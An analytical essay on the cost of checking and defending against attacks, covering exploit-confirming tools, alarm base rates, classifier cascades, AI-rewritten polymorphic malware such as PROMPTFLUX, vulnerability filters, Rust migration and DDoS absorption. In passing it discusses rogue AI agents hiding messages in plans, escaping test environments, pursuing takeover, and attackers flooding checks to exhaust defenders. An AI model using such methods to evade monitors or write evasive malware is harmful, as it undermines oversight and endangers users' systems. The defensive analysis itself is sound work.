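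In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that people get the intuition that checking is easier than generating from thinking about NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is a program that finishes. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell for every program whether it will finish. A commenter suggests a more practical example. Making a number that is the product of exactly two primes is easy, but a recipient who has only the number must factor it to confirm the claim. If the sender includes the two primes, checking is easy again.

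In the main reply to Wentworth, a commenter argues that people who delegate work can refuse whatever is hard to check. If it isn't obvious that a program finishes, they can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The commenter accepts that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but argues that it is usually quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. Someone responds further down the thread that reviewing seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every fault, and that an adversary will look for the cases that fool them. Another commenter asks how fixing one reported problem after another could ever show that none remain.

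These commenters were discussing whether people can delegate work to AI, where refusal is a good answer because the person can ask again. For a defender, the consequences of refusing vary. Rejecting an unreadable patch does little harm if another is easy to get, but rejecting a report that is hard to check may leave a serious flaw open, and a company can't refuse all its customers' logins.

### Reported flaws

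Confirming a flaw is the defender's easiest task when the report includes a working demonstration, and neither Wei's argument nor Wentworth's contradicts this. When the demonstration is missing, as it often is, a service can try to build one. *V2E* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this for smart contracts. The tool finds the public functions that lead to the suspect code, has a language model write an exploit, and runs it in a test environment. It confirms the flaw only if the exploit triggers it and earns the attacker a profit. Otherwise, it revises the exploit and tries again.

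One V2E example shows why running the code is better than reading it. A contract pays out a withdrawal before updating the customer's balance, so an attacker can call the function again before the update and withdraw too much. The theft works with an older compiler, but compilers from version 0.8 add an arithmetic check that stops it. Existing detection tools raise the same alarm in both cases. V2E runs the exploit, finds that the attacker gains nothing under the newer compiler, and dismisses the alarm.

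The researchers tested V2E on 264 contracts they had labelled by hand, 124 with exploitable flaws and 140 with false alarms. It confirmed 102 of the exploitable flaws and dismissed 71 of the false alarms. Its precision of 91.9% implies that it wrongly confirmed about nine false alarms, which leaves about 60 that it apparently neither confirmed nor dismissed. If people checked those 60 and the 22 exploitable flaws that V2E failed to confirm, they would read about 82 cases instead of 264.

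A defender could avoid even that work by closing every report without a working exploit, but it would then close the reports of 18% of the real flaws. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw proves very little, because dismissing the report means claiming that no input or setting would make the flaw exploitable. This is probably why OpenSSL's developers often find it harder to dismiss a report than to confirm one.

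V2E's profit test also works better for theft than for sabotage. A rogue agent might use a flaw to freeze a contract's money without gaining any itself, and V2E would classify that flaw as a false alarm. Ordinary software often has no such clear measure of harm. In their study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues say that judging reports earned the fewest points partly because it is "semi-subjective". Curl's maintainers had the same difficulty with the AI scans, in which most findings were real but few were vulnerabilities.

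### Patches

Anyone can rerun the original proof of concept to see whether a patch stops it. It is harder to check that the patch stops every other input that reaches the same flaw and leaves everything else working, because that is again a claim about all inputs. The contest's organisers made their check stricter by running each patch against every team's proofs of concept, but each of these is still only one example. In the separate test of two patching agents, reviewers spent two person-weeks reading 110 patches that had passed the automatic checks and rejected 46 of them.

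More elaborate tests need not take much computing. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) presents a way to check mathematical models that a language model has written for problems such as planning deliveries within a budget. The method changes some of the numbers, solves the problem again and looks for results that would reveal a mistake. For example, loosening a limit should never make the best plan worse. On average, the checks involved solving the problem 25 times and took 0.014 seconds on one processor core, at about a thousandth of the cost of writing the model with a small language model on a data-centre chip.

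A failed test of this kind proves there is an error, but passing doesn't rule out errors that the tests can't detect. The tests also need little computation only when the problems are ordinary. In the worst case, the number of solutions grows with the square of the number of items in the model, and a hostile sender would look for that case.

Somebody also has to decide what to test. Alperen Keles argues that a machine checks only the facts a person has chosen to state, and he doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. A software tool can in principle prove that the code does what Wentworth wants, but he expects that describing what he wants in the tool's language would take as much work as writing the code.

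A patch therefore takes much less work to check than to write if the project already has thorough tests, but the difference shrinks as the tests get worse. The defender can usually choose who writes its patches, though, and one commenter on Wentworth's essay says that a good reviewer asks for a simpler version of anything hard to follow. The remaining danger is that the reviewer understands a patch but wrongly approves it.

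### Checking by reading

When a service can't check an answer by running something, it has to rely on a language model's judgement. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three models solved difficult maths problems with how well they checked their own solutions. Human annotators marked each step as right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps it had written. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right.

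This is an easier test than it sounds, because a model that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, making the two shares equal. The result shows that the models did better than automatic approval, and it gives some support to the paper's suggestion that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. Using weaker checkers could save money, since *Variation in Verification* (2025) notes that developers often use the strongest models for checking.

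Other experiments show that the advantage depends on the task. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models almost never produced a valid answer to one problem about reading genetic sequences, yet several could tell valid answers from invalid ones. Another task was to write a DNA sequence backwards with each letter replaced by its partner, which a model can check letter by letter. Correctly rejecting an answer had more effect on what a model did next in this task than in the harder scientific tasks. A checking service may therefore detect a problem and still fail to act on it.

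Factual questions often involve no reasoning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the models were reliably better at checking these facts than at recalling them, but only within a certain range of exposure during training. It also cites work on other kinds of tasks where models seemed better at generating answers than at checking them.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, cites peer review as evidence that checking is easier than generating. Writing a paper for the AI conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement rate is less impressive than Leike suggests, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. He also warns that inputs designed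 to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. The errors in *Hard2Verify* were honest mistakes, so its results may overstate how well a model would check a rogue agent's work.

### Files, messages and plans

To approve a file, a defender has to conclude that it will do no harm, and the sender may have designed it to look harmless. Running the file in isolation shows only what it does on that occasion, so a program that waits until a later date to do harm would pass. Similarly, some sequences in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* pass several quick checks and fail only under a longer scan. Attackers can also hide a file's contents by encrypting them. Leike points out that encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the encrypted data that the picture contains a dog.

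The defender gains most here by limiting what it accepts. A commenter on Wentworth's first post gives the example of websites that don't let users post HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless. Users write in a much simpler notation instead, and the site just has to check that a message contains only permitted elements. This does not help with false claims in plain text, where the essay problem remains. Limiting what is accepted also takes useful features away from honest users. A company that refused all encrypted files, for example, would need another way to receive confidential documents.

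An agent's plan is probably the hardest of these things to check. A plan might contain a hidden message, and showing that it contains none means ruling out every way of hiding one. The same discussion suggests that judging whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world may be harder still, comparable to problems in a class computer scientists call PSPACE. That class includes working out who can force a win in many board games, where judging a move means considering every possible reply.

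The defender may also be unable to try the plan out. Leike considers code that might contain a way to escape its test environment. If nobody dares to run the code before reviewing it, he thinks checking it for hidden flaws could be harder than rewriting it from scratch.

With a bounded service, the defender can do a simpler check: whether each step stays within the service's permissions. A triage service with permission to read source code and record a verdict doesn't need to open a network connection, so a program can, with very little computation, reject a plan that includes one. But permitted steps can still do harm in combination. For example, a service allowed to read confidential reports and reply to their senders could send one person's report to another.

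### One attack in 10,000 events

A check that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive to use if real attacks are rare. Saghir says that security logs commonly contain one real signal for every 10,000 irrelevant entries. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that an automated check detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. For every 10,000 events, it would flag an average of 0.99 attacks and 99.99 harmless events, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

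If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Raising *d* to 100% barely changes the result. The defender would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.01% to make half the alarms real.

If the automated check costs a tenth of a cent, screening 10,000 events costs $10. If having a person review each of the 101 alarms costs $150, the reviews cost about $15,150 in total. That is about $1.51 per event screened, or roughly 1,500 times the cost of the automated check.

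If the same check were run on curl's reports, about 15% of which described real vulnerabilities in 2026, 95% of its alarms would be real. No check of reports is this accurate, but the comparison shows that an error rate means little without knowing what share of the cases a service checks are real.

### Cheap checks first

A defender can reduce the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and a more expensive one examines only what the first has flagged. In the example, suppose the second check costs $1, recognises 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless events. These are the expected costs for 10,000 events:

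| | One check, then people | Two checks, then people |
|---|---|---|
| First check | $10 | $10 |
| Second check | | $101 |
| Cases that people read | 101 | 3 |
| Human work | $15,147 | $441 |
| Total | $15,157 | $552 |
| Attacks flagged to people | 99% | 94% |

The cascade cuts the total by a factor of 27. Using the second check on all 10,000 events would cost $10,000 before anyone read an alarm. But a later stage of a cascade can miss attacks that an earlier one caught. Here the second check misses about one more attack in every 200,000 events, so the cascade saves money only if a missed attack does less than about $295,000 of damage. The saving also depends on the two checks making different mistakes, because a second check that misclassified the same harmless events as the first would clear few of them.

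Zhang, Nan and colleagues tested V2E as a second stage that checks other tools' findings. It cut the false-positive rate by 76.9% for Slither, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in contracts. For two other detectors, the rate fell by 56.9% and 65%. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the fiftyfold one in the example.

Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers that screen conversations with its models for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that screening added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which lightweight classifiers screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. The cascade, combined with lightweight detectors that read the model's internal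 signals, used a fortieth of the compute of a single full classifier, with a refusal rate of 0.05%.

Even these rates would leave most alarms false if attacks were as rare as in the example. Assuming that every refusal was a mistake and that the system caught 99% of attacks, about 17% of its alarms would be real. That is much better than 1%, and no person has to read each alarm because the classifier refuses the request itself. When it is wrong, a legitimate user doesn't get an answer. A security team could also avoid reviewing alarms by automatically blocking every flagged login, but it would lock out about five legitimate users for every attacker.

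These averages assume ordinary traffic. An ordinary harmless event costs the defender in the example about four cents under the cascade. If an attacker learns to make harmless events that always trigger the first check, each one costs the defender about $4, compared with $150 when people read every alarm. If the events trigger both checks, each one costs $151, and the cascade saves nothing.

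## When does a defence paid for once beat answering every variant?

A cascade reduces the work of checking events, but it still does some work for every event, and the attacker decides how many events there are. This matters most for polymorphic attacks, whose form changes with each copy while their effect stays the same. If the defender has to study each new form, it must repeat that work every time the attacker makes one.

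Attackers could make new malware variants at almost no cost long before AI could write them. The security company Arete dates the first polymorphic malware to the early 1990s. A typical polymorphic program encrypts its own body with a new key whenever it copies itself, and puts a short decryption routine in front. With a 32-bit key, one body has about 4.3 billion encrypted forms, and each takes a fraction of a second to make.

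Language models can also change the encrypted program itself. Arete notes that older polymorphic malware mostly varied its encryption or disguise and did not add new code or functions. Once decrypted, every copy was the same program and took the same actions, so antivirus software had something constant to look for. A model can rewrite the same tool with different commands in a different order. At 2026 prices, a cheap model could probably do this to a short script for about a cent.

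### How well self-rewriting malware has worked

In June 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group found PROMPTFLUX, a script that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), its developer had switched off the script's self-update function, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

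Every rewritten copy of PROMPTFLUX had to carry the same decoy program, the same instructions for the next rewrite and the same access key for Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware, which presumably stopped the rewriting in every copy at once. A rogue agent that ran a model on its own hardware could not be stopped this way.

Later programs got a little further. Google's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, which has Gemini write part of its code and runs the result in memory, leaving no file to scan. Google thought that one person or a small group was still testing it, and said that no experimental AI technique had yet transformed the threat. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers were targeting Ukrainian organisations with two programs whose malicious code was hidden among AI-written filler. The disguise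 was clumsy, as one program checked 32 times whether daylight saving was in force and the other had comments marking parts of its code as unused.

In November 2026, Google was most concerned about attackers automating whole attacks, including turning new patches into exploits, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. But Google's chief threat analyst told the press that most attackers were still targeting known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale (quoted in Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google also noted that automated tools can produce recognisable network traffic, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

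Malware authors are trying to use AI models to rewrite their code, but there is little public evidence that this gets past defences that stopped older polymorphic malware. A more capable agent might do better.

### What one payment covers

Defences differ in how much the attacker has to change before the defender must pay again.

| Defence | What one payment covers | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
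| Signature for one sample | Files that contain a chosen stretch of the sample | Any change to that stretch |
| Detection by behaviour | Programs that take the same suspicious actions | Other actions with the same result |
| Filter for one vulnerability | Attacks on that flaw that pass through the filter | A route that avoids the filter |
| Patch | Attacks on that flaw, on machines that have installed it | A different flaw |
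| Removal of a class of flaws | Every flaw of that kind in the converted code | Another kind of flaw, or unconverted code |

A signature is a per-instance defence, meaning the defender must do new work for every attack or variant. The defender pays for an amortized defence once, and it then stops a whole class of attacks at little or no further cost. Behavioural detection falls between the two.

The last three rows help only when the attack exploits a flaw. PROMPTFLUX apparently relied on people opening a file with a tempting name, so there was no flaw to patch. An amortized defence against such attacks is to let computers run only programs on an approved list. No variant would be on the list, however a model had written it, but staff would have to wait for approval whenever they needed new software.

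### The break-even number

Suppose that *n* variants arrive and the defender pays *c* to answer each one, for a total of *cn*. An amortized defence with fixed cost *F* and marginal cost *m* costs *F* + *mn*. It is cheaper when *F* + *mn* < *cn*, which gives:

*n* > *F*/(*c* − *m*)

If *m* is as large as *c*, the amortized defence never pays for itself.

This example uses assumed figures. A service spends 50 cents analysing each new variant and writing a signature, and passes one in a hundred to a person at $150 each, so the average cost per variant, *c*, is $2. A filter for the flaw takes 200 hours to build and test at $150 an hour, so its upfront cost, *F*, is $30,000. Filtering one attempt costs a cent, and so does making a variant. The filter breaks even at about 15,100 variants.

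| Variants | Attacker spends | Signatures cost | Filter costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $2,000 | $30,010 |
| 15,100 | $151 | $30,200 | $30,151 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 | $31,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |

The defender always spends 200 times as much as the attacker when it uses signatures. With the filter, it spends 3,000 times as much at first but only four times as much by the millionth variant. A single program that rewrote itself every hour, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to, would take about 21 months to reach the break-even point, while a thousand infected machines, each rewriting the program hourly, would take 15 hours.

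The example understates the cost of signatures, because nobody can write one until someone has seen the variant. If one new variant in a thousand does $10,000 of damage before its signature is ready, *c* rises to $12 and the filter breaks even at about 2,500 variants. Human review has the opposite effect. If *c* stays at $2 but a person has to look at 1% of the attempts the filter blocks, *m* rises to $1.51 and the break-even point to about 61,000 variants, so a filter should usually just count what it has blocked.

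A defender rarely knows *n* in advance. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last. If the skier rents until the rent paid equals the price of skis, and then buys them, they never spend more than twice what they would have spent had they known the length of the season. By the same rule, the defender here would write signatures for the first 15,100 variants and then build the filter. If 100,000 variants came, it would spend about $61,000, compared with $31,000 if it had built the filter at the start.

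Waiting to build a filter makes sense because attackers ignore most flaws. At $30,000 each, filters for all of the roughly 95,000 CVEs published in 2026 would cost $2.85 billion, while filters for the 200 or so that attackers were known to be exploiting would cost $6 million. But the ski-rental rule assumes that the defender can have the filter as soon as they decide to buy it. One engineer would need five weeks to build this filter, and the attacker could reach the break-even point within a day.

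### Why nobody can recognise every variant

A detector that recognised every variant on its own would bring *c* down to the cost of running it, and the defender would hardly need the filter. Fred Cohen showed in *Computer Viruses* (1984) that no detector can do this perfectly. For any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the result is "not a virus" and does nothing if the result is "virus", so either result would be wrong.

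A defender can get around Cohen's result in the same ways as Rice's theorem. Real viruses also have a limited length, so a detector could in principle try every possible mutation. In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003), Diomidis Spinellis constructed a strain of such viruses for which a reliable detector could also solve the satisfiability problem, the problem of determining whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with 50 variables has about a quadrillion combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. But this is a worst case, and practical programs solve many large formulas quickly.

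Shellcode is the small piece of machine code that an exploit delivers to its target. When it is encrypted, a scanner can recognise only the short decoder in front. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Yingbo Song and colleagues found empirically that working decoders vary too widely for signatures or statistical models to capture. They concluded that modelling normal content is a more promising defence than modelling malicious content. A list of approved programs follows the same principle.

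These results limit how well a defender can recognise an attack by its form. The defender can still check whether an input would trigger a particular flaw, which is often much simpler.

### Filters that ignore what the attack looks like

Helen Wang and colleagues at Microsoft proposed filters of this kind in *Shield* (2004). The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows why they work. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, which copied a name from a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. A filter can drop any message in which the name is too long. The attacker can keep rewriting the rest of the message, but the attack fails unless the name is long enough to overflow that memory.

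Microsoft had released a patch for this flaw six months before Slammer, but many machines did not have it. Wang and colleagues argued that administrators would install a filter sooner than a patch, because a filter leaves the program unchanged and is easy to test and remove. The filter has to parse the protocol and have access to the unencrypted message. It also has to examine every message, so *m* is never quite zero. Red Hat's temporary firewall rule for the kernel flaw of autumn 2026 was a crude version of the same idea.

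In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (2006), David Brumley and colleagues showed how to generate such filters automatically from a single exploit. A perfect filter would match exactly the inputs that trigger the flaw, but it might have to be as complicated as the original program and might never finish running. A text pattern is much faster, but it may block harmless inputs or miss harmful ones. A program may also reach the same flaw by several routes, and a single exploit shows only one of them. An attacker could get past the filter by finding another route, but that takes more work than changing an encryption key.

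Writing such a filter would suit a bounded service, because the task has a clear end and the service can test the result by replaying the exploit and a sample of ordinary traffic. Testing with ordinary traffic is essential because the filter may block legitimate use, as nearly all of the Gemini agent's smart-contract patches did.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Filters and patches deal with one flaw at a time, but the choice of programming language can prevent a whole class of flaws. Memory-safety flaws arise when a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it, or uses memory it has already released. C and C++ leave programmers to avoid these mistakes themselves. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them, except in blocks marked "unsafe".

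Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 by 2024. In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*), compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. An estimate based on one case is imprecise, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. People have also had less time to search the newer code.

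The one flaw was an overflow in unsafe code in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. It would not have been exploitable on most Android devices anyway, because the memory allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible pages, so an overflow causes a crash instead of silently corrupting other data. This is another amortized defence, and it also works for C++.

Rust may not be expensive for new code. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google rolls back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. These are Google's own figures, and its developers may have chosen Rust for the parts that suited it. If the figures hold more generally, *F* is mostly the cost of training and tools, and the project recovers some of it through faster work.

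Proving that software is correct removes far more kinds of flaw but takes much more work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved mathematically that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification says, which rules out overflows and many other errors. *seL4* (2009) reports that the kernel's 8,700 or so lines of C needed some 200,000 lines of proof. The proof took 11 person-years, on top of nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

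At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 11 person-years cost $3.3 million, or about $380 per line of C. Klein and colleagues thought a similar kernel would take about six person-years the next time, which would be roughly $200 a line. Developers must also update the proof when they change the code. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine code worked correctly, though later work covered the compiled program too. A proof also doesn't prevent dangerous behaviour that the specification allows.

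### Does AI lower the fixed cost?

The largest published test of AI code translation is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner has an interest in the result because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

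Sumner first had Claude write rules for translating Zig patterns into Rust and work out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated the files. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. The combined code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which Claude fixed in the same way. Sumner merged the port when it passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform.

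The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers would have needed a year, or $900,000 at $150 an hour. Even that may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can easily take 18 or more because developers keep adding features to the old version in the meantime. Finishing in 11 days largely avoids this problem.

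The break-even formula works here too, if *n* counts flaws instead of variants. Each accepted finding in the Firefox example cost about $2,570 to find and repair. At that price, a port by hand would pay for itself after preventing about 350 flaws, and the AI port after about 64. If Sumner worked 12-hour days at $150 an hour, including his time would raise the AI port's break-even point to 72 flaws. The first Rust version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version, but these include memory leaks and miscoloured text that would not be worth $2,570 each to repair.

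The $165,000 is also far from the full cost, because it excludes the test suite Bun already had. That suite makes over a million checks on each main platform. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the new version as easily as the old one. A project without such tests would have to build them first or accept a port that nobody could check.

No person has read all of the roughly one million lines the port added. Sumner says he read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. But those reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, and may miss the same errors. Later checks included 11 rounds of security review, again by an Anthropic tool, and automated tests that ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

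The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One arose because Rust drops certain checks and any code inside them from release builds, while the matching Zig code had always run. Anthropic has used the new version inside Claude Code since June, but Willison noted on 19 July that Bun had not yet released it outside its test channel.

The conversion is also incomplete. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. Some of the protection didn't require a new language. The port carried over one mistake from the Zig version that could have caused a write past the end of a list, but Rust stopped the program instead. Zig would have done the same if the developers had not turned off its bounds checks on macOS and Linux.

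In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme that aims to automate a harder kind of translation, with the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. Sumner deliberately had Claude follow the old code closely instead, and left reducing the unsafe code for later. A close translation is easier to compare with the original, but it tends to need more unsafe blocks.

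Proofs may be a better task for AI than translation, because a program can check them. In *Baldur* (2023), Emily First and colleagues tested AI-written proofs in Isabelle, the proof system used for seL4. Their model and an earlier tool together proved 65.7% of 6,336 theorems without help. Newer models presumably do better, but these theorems came from an existing library, and the share proved for a large program could be much lower. If AI cut the cost of a proof like seL4's by 90%, proving Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust at that reduced cost per line would still cost about $30 million. People would also have to write the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

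### What stays uncovered

When defenders eliminate one class of vulnerability, attackers can use another. In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had an exploit it believed was AI-developed, for a previously unknown flaw. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login step, because a developer had written a wrong assumption about trust into the program. Rust's compiler would not have caught that mistake. Google adds that language models are good at finding errors of this kind, which fuzzers usually miss because they don't cause crashes. On Android, more than 80% of vulnerabilities are now unrelated to memory safety.

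Attackers can also exploit old code, and Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), he and Alex Rebert argued that this matters less than it seems, because developers find and fix flaws as code ages. They estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. That was a good reason to use Rust in new code first, but AI search has weakened it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and the Linux kernel flaw of autumn 2026 was a memory-safety error in C. A defender who converts 90% of a system therefore removes less than 90% of the danger, because a competent attacker will search the other 10%.

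A memory-safe language can prevent flaws in new code, whereas filters and patches cover only flaws that someone has already found. At Android's historical rate, a million new lines of C++ would contain about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, which would cost $2.57 million to find and repair at the Firefox price. The same amount of Rust would probably contain one or none. It would still contain other kinds of mistake, and AI now lets developers produce code much faster.

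Removing a class of bugs gives an agent that is only trying to waste a defender's time fewer ways to do it. A maintainer could quickly dismiss a report of memory corruption in a Rust program with no unsafe code, though most large Rust programs have some. But if curl were rewritten in Rust, an agent could still report problems with an almost endless number of odd combinations of options.

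## Can interception be made as cheap as the attack it stops?

Patches and memory-safe languages stop attacks that exploit a flaw in a program. A flood of network traffic doesn't need a flaw, and neither does a drone carrying explosives, so the defender has to intercept them on their way to the target. Large networks now intercept traffic floods very cheaply. Ukraine has made intercepting drones much cheaper, though with more getting through.

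### How a large network absorbs a flood

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the flood comes from many machines at once. In the largest attacks, most of these are hijacked devices, such as webcams and television boxes, and a group of them under one controller is a botnet. In May 2025 a botnet sent 7.3 terabits (trillion bits) per second to a customer of Cloudflare, a company whose network protects more than 20% of the web. Yoachimik (2025), in *Defending the Internet*, describes how Cloudflare's system handled it:

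1. Spread the traffic. Cloudflare's data centres all announce the same internet address, a technique called anycast, so each packet goes to the nearest one. The attack came from more than 122,000 addresses and landed in 477 data centres, an average of about 15 gigabits per second each.
2. Derive a rule. Each server samples the packets it receives and looks for features they share. It tries several possible patterns and picks the one that best matches the attack. To avoid blocking ordinary traffic, it acts only when the number of matches passes a threshold.
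3. Drop the packets. The servers discard whatever matches, close to where it was sent, and pass the pattern on to each other.
4. Remove the rule. It expires when the attack ends.

The attack lasted 45 seconds, and Yoachimik says nobody at Cloudflare had to do anything. The filter is much like a bounded service, since it does one task and then removes itself.

The record has since risen to 31.4 terabits per second, in a 35-second attack in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). Cloudflare self-reported both that record and the figures below, which come from its threat report for the first half of 2026 and its report for the third quarter.

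| | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks stopped | 23.2 million | 18.2 million |
| Attacks above 1 terabit per second | 935 | 251 |
| Attacks over in under ten minutes | 90.6% | 96% |

Cloudflare says its systems stopped all 18.2 million of the later attacks "autonomously". It doesn't say how many attacks got through or how many legitimate users the filters blocked, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

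Independent checks cover the size of the attacks better than the quality of the defence. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) confirms attacks of about 30 terabits per second, although Cloudflare was among the companies that helped investigate. In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) compared 24 industry reports and ten data sets. They found that even the most detailed reports did not clearly explain how attacks were identified, and that some used numbers chosen to make the threat look worse. Companies also count attacks differently. Netscout, which also sells protection, recorded 9.1 million in the first half of 2026 (Gibson, *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, 2026), well under half of Cloudflare's count.

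### Why the next flood costs so little

A network this large has already paid for most of what it needs to absorb an attack. Prince, who runs Cloudflare, explains in *The Relative Cost of Bandwidth Around the World* that large networks usually pay each month for their peak incoming or outgoing traffic, whichever is greater, excluding roughly the busiest 36 hours. Cloudflare sent out four to five times as much traffic as it received, so an attack mostly filled incoming capacity that cost nothing extra. He wrote this when Cloudflare had only 28 data centres, and the proportions may have changed.

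Cloudflare's financial results give a rough upper limit on what it spends to stop each attack. Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports a gross profit of $452.6 million and a gross margin of 73.6%, which implies that delivering all of Cloudflare's services cost about $162 million that quarter. Cloudflare's published counts imply about 10.9 million attacks in the same period, so even if the whole $162 million had been spent on stopping them, each would have cost about $15 to stop. The true figure must be far lower, because the same network also delivers customers' websites.

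Attackers could rent part of the record-breaking botnet for a few hundred dollars, according to Techlomedia's *Cloudflare Q3 2025 DDoS Report Shows Aisuru Botnet Pushing Attacks* (2025). At $300 per attack, Cloudflare's cost-exchange ratio would be at most 0.05. The many small attacks probably cost their senders much less than $300, but they also take less capacity to absorb. For victims without such protection, the ratio can be much higher. The Justice Department says some lost tens of thousands of dollars, and a $30,000 loss from a $300 attack would give a ratio of 100.

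A single website could not sensibly buy this protection for itself. Prince uses an illustrative price of $10 a month per megabit per second. At that price, enough capacity for the record attack, which lasted 35 seconds, would cost $314 million a month. At a hundredth of the price, it would still cost about $3.1 million a month.

About 4,300 large customers, 1.3% of Cloudflare's 332,000 paying customers, supply 73% of its revenue, while smaller sites get free protection from floods. When Cloudflare stopped charging by the size of an attack in 2017, it said that virtually every competitor charged customers more after an attack. The capacity to absorb floods also needs continual investment, and Converge Digest links a fall in Cloudflare's gross margin, from 76.4% to 73.6% in a year, to spending on its network. Hiesgen and colleagues add that concentrating websites in a few large networks has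 protected the sites from floods but strengthened those networks' hold on the market.

An attacker might overload one region of Cloudflare's network long before overloading the whole, even though the network's total capacity of 500 terabits per second is about 16 times the record attack. Roughly a quarter of the traffic in the May 2025 attack came from Brazil and another quarter from Vietnam. If a quarter of a record-sized attack came from one country, the data centres nearby would receive nearly 8 terabits per second, while Cloudflare's capacity averages about 1.5 terabits per second per city.

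### Missiles against $35,000 drones

In air defence, every interception uses up resources. Russia now makes its own version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the American defence think tank CSIS, puts the price at about $35,000 per drone. CSIS found that fewer than 10% hit their targets, so each hit costs Russia at least $350,000. It still considers the Shahed the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal, because Russia can launch large numbers almost every day and wear down Ukraine's defences.

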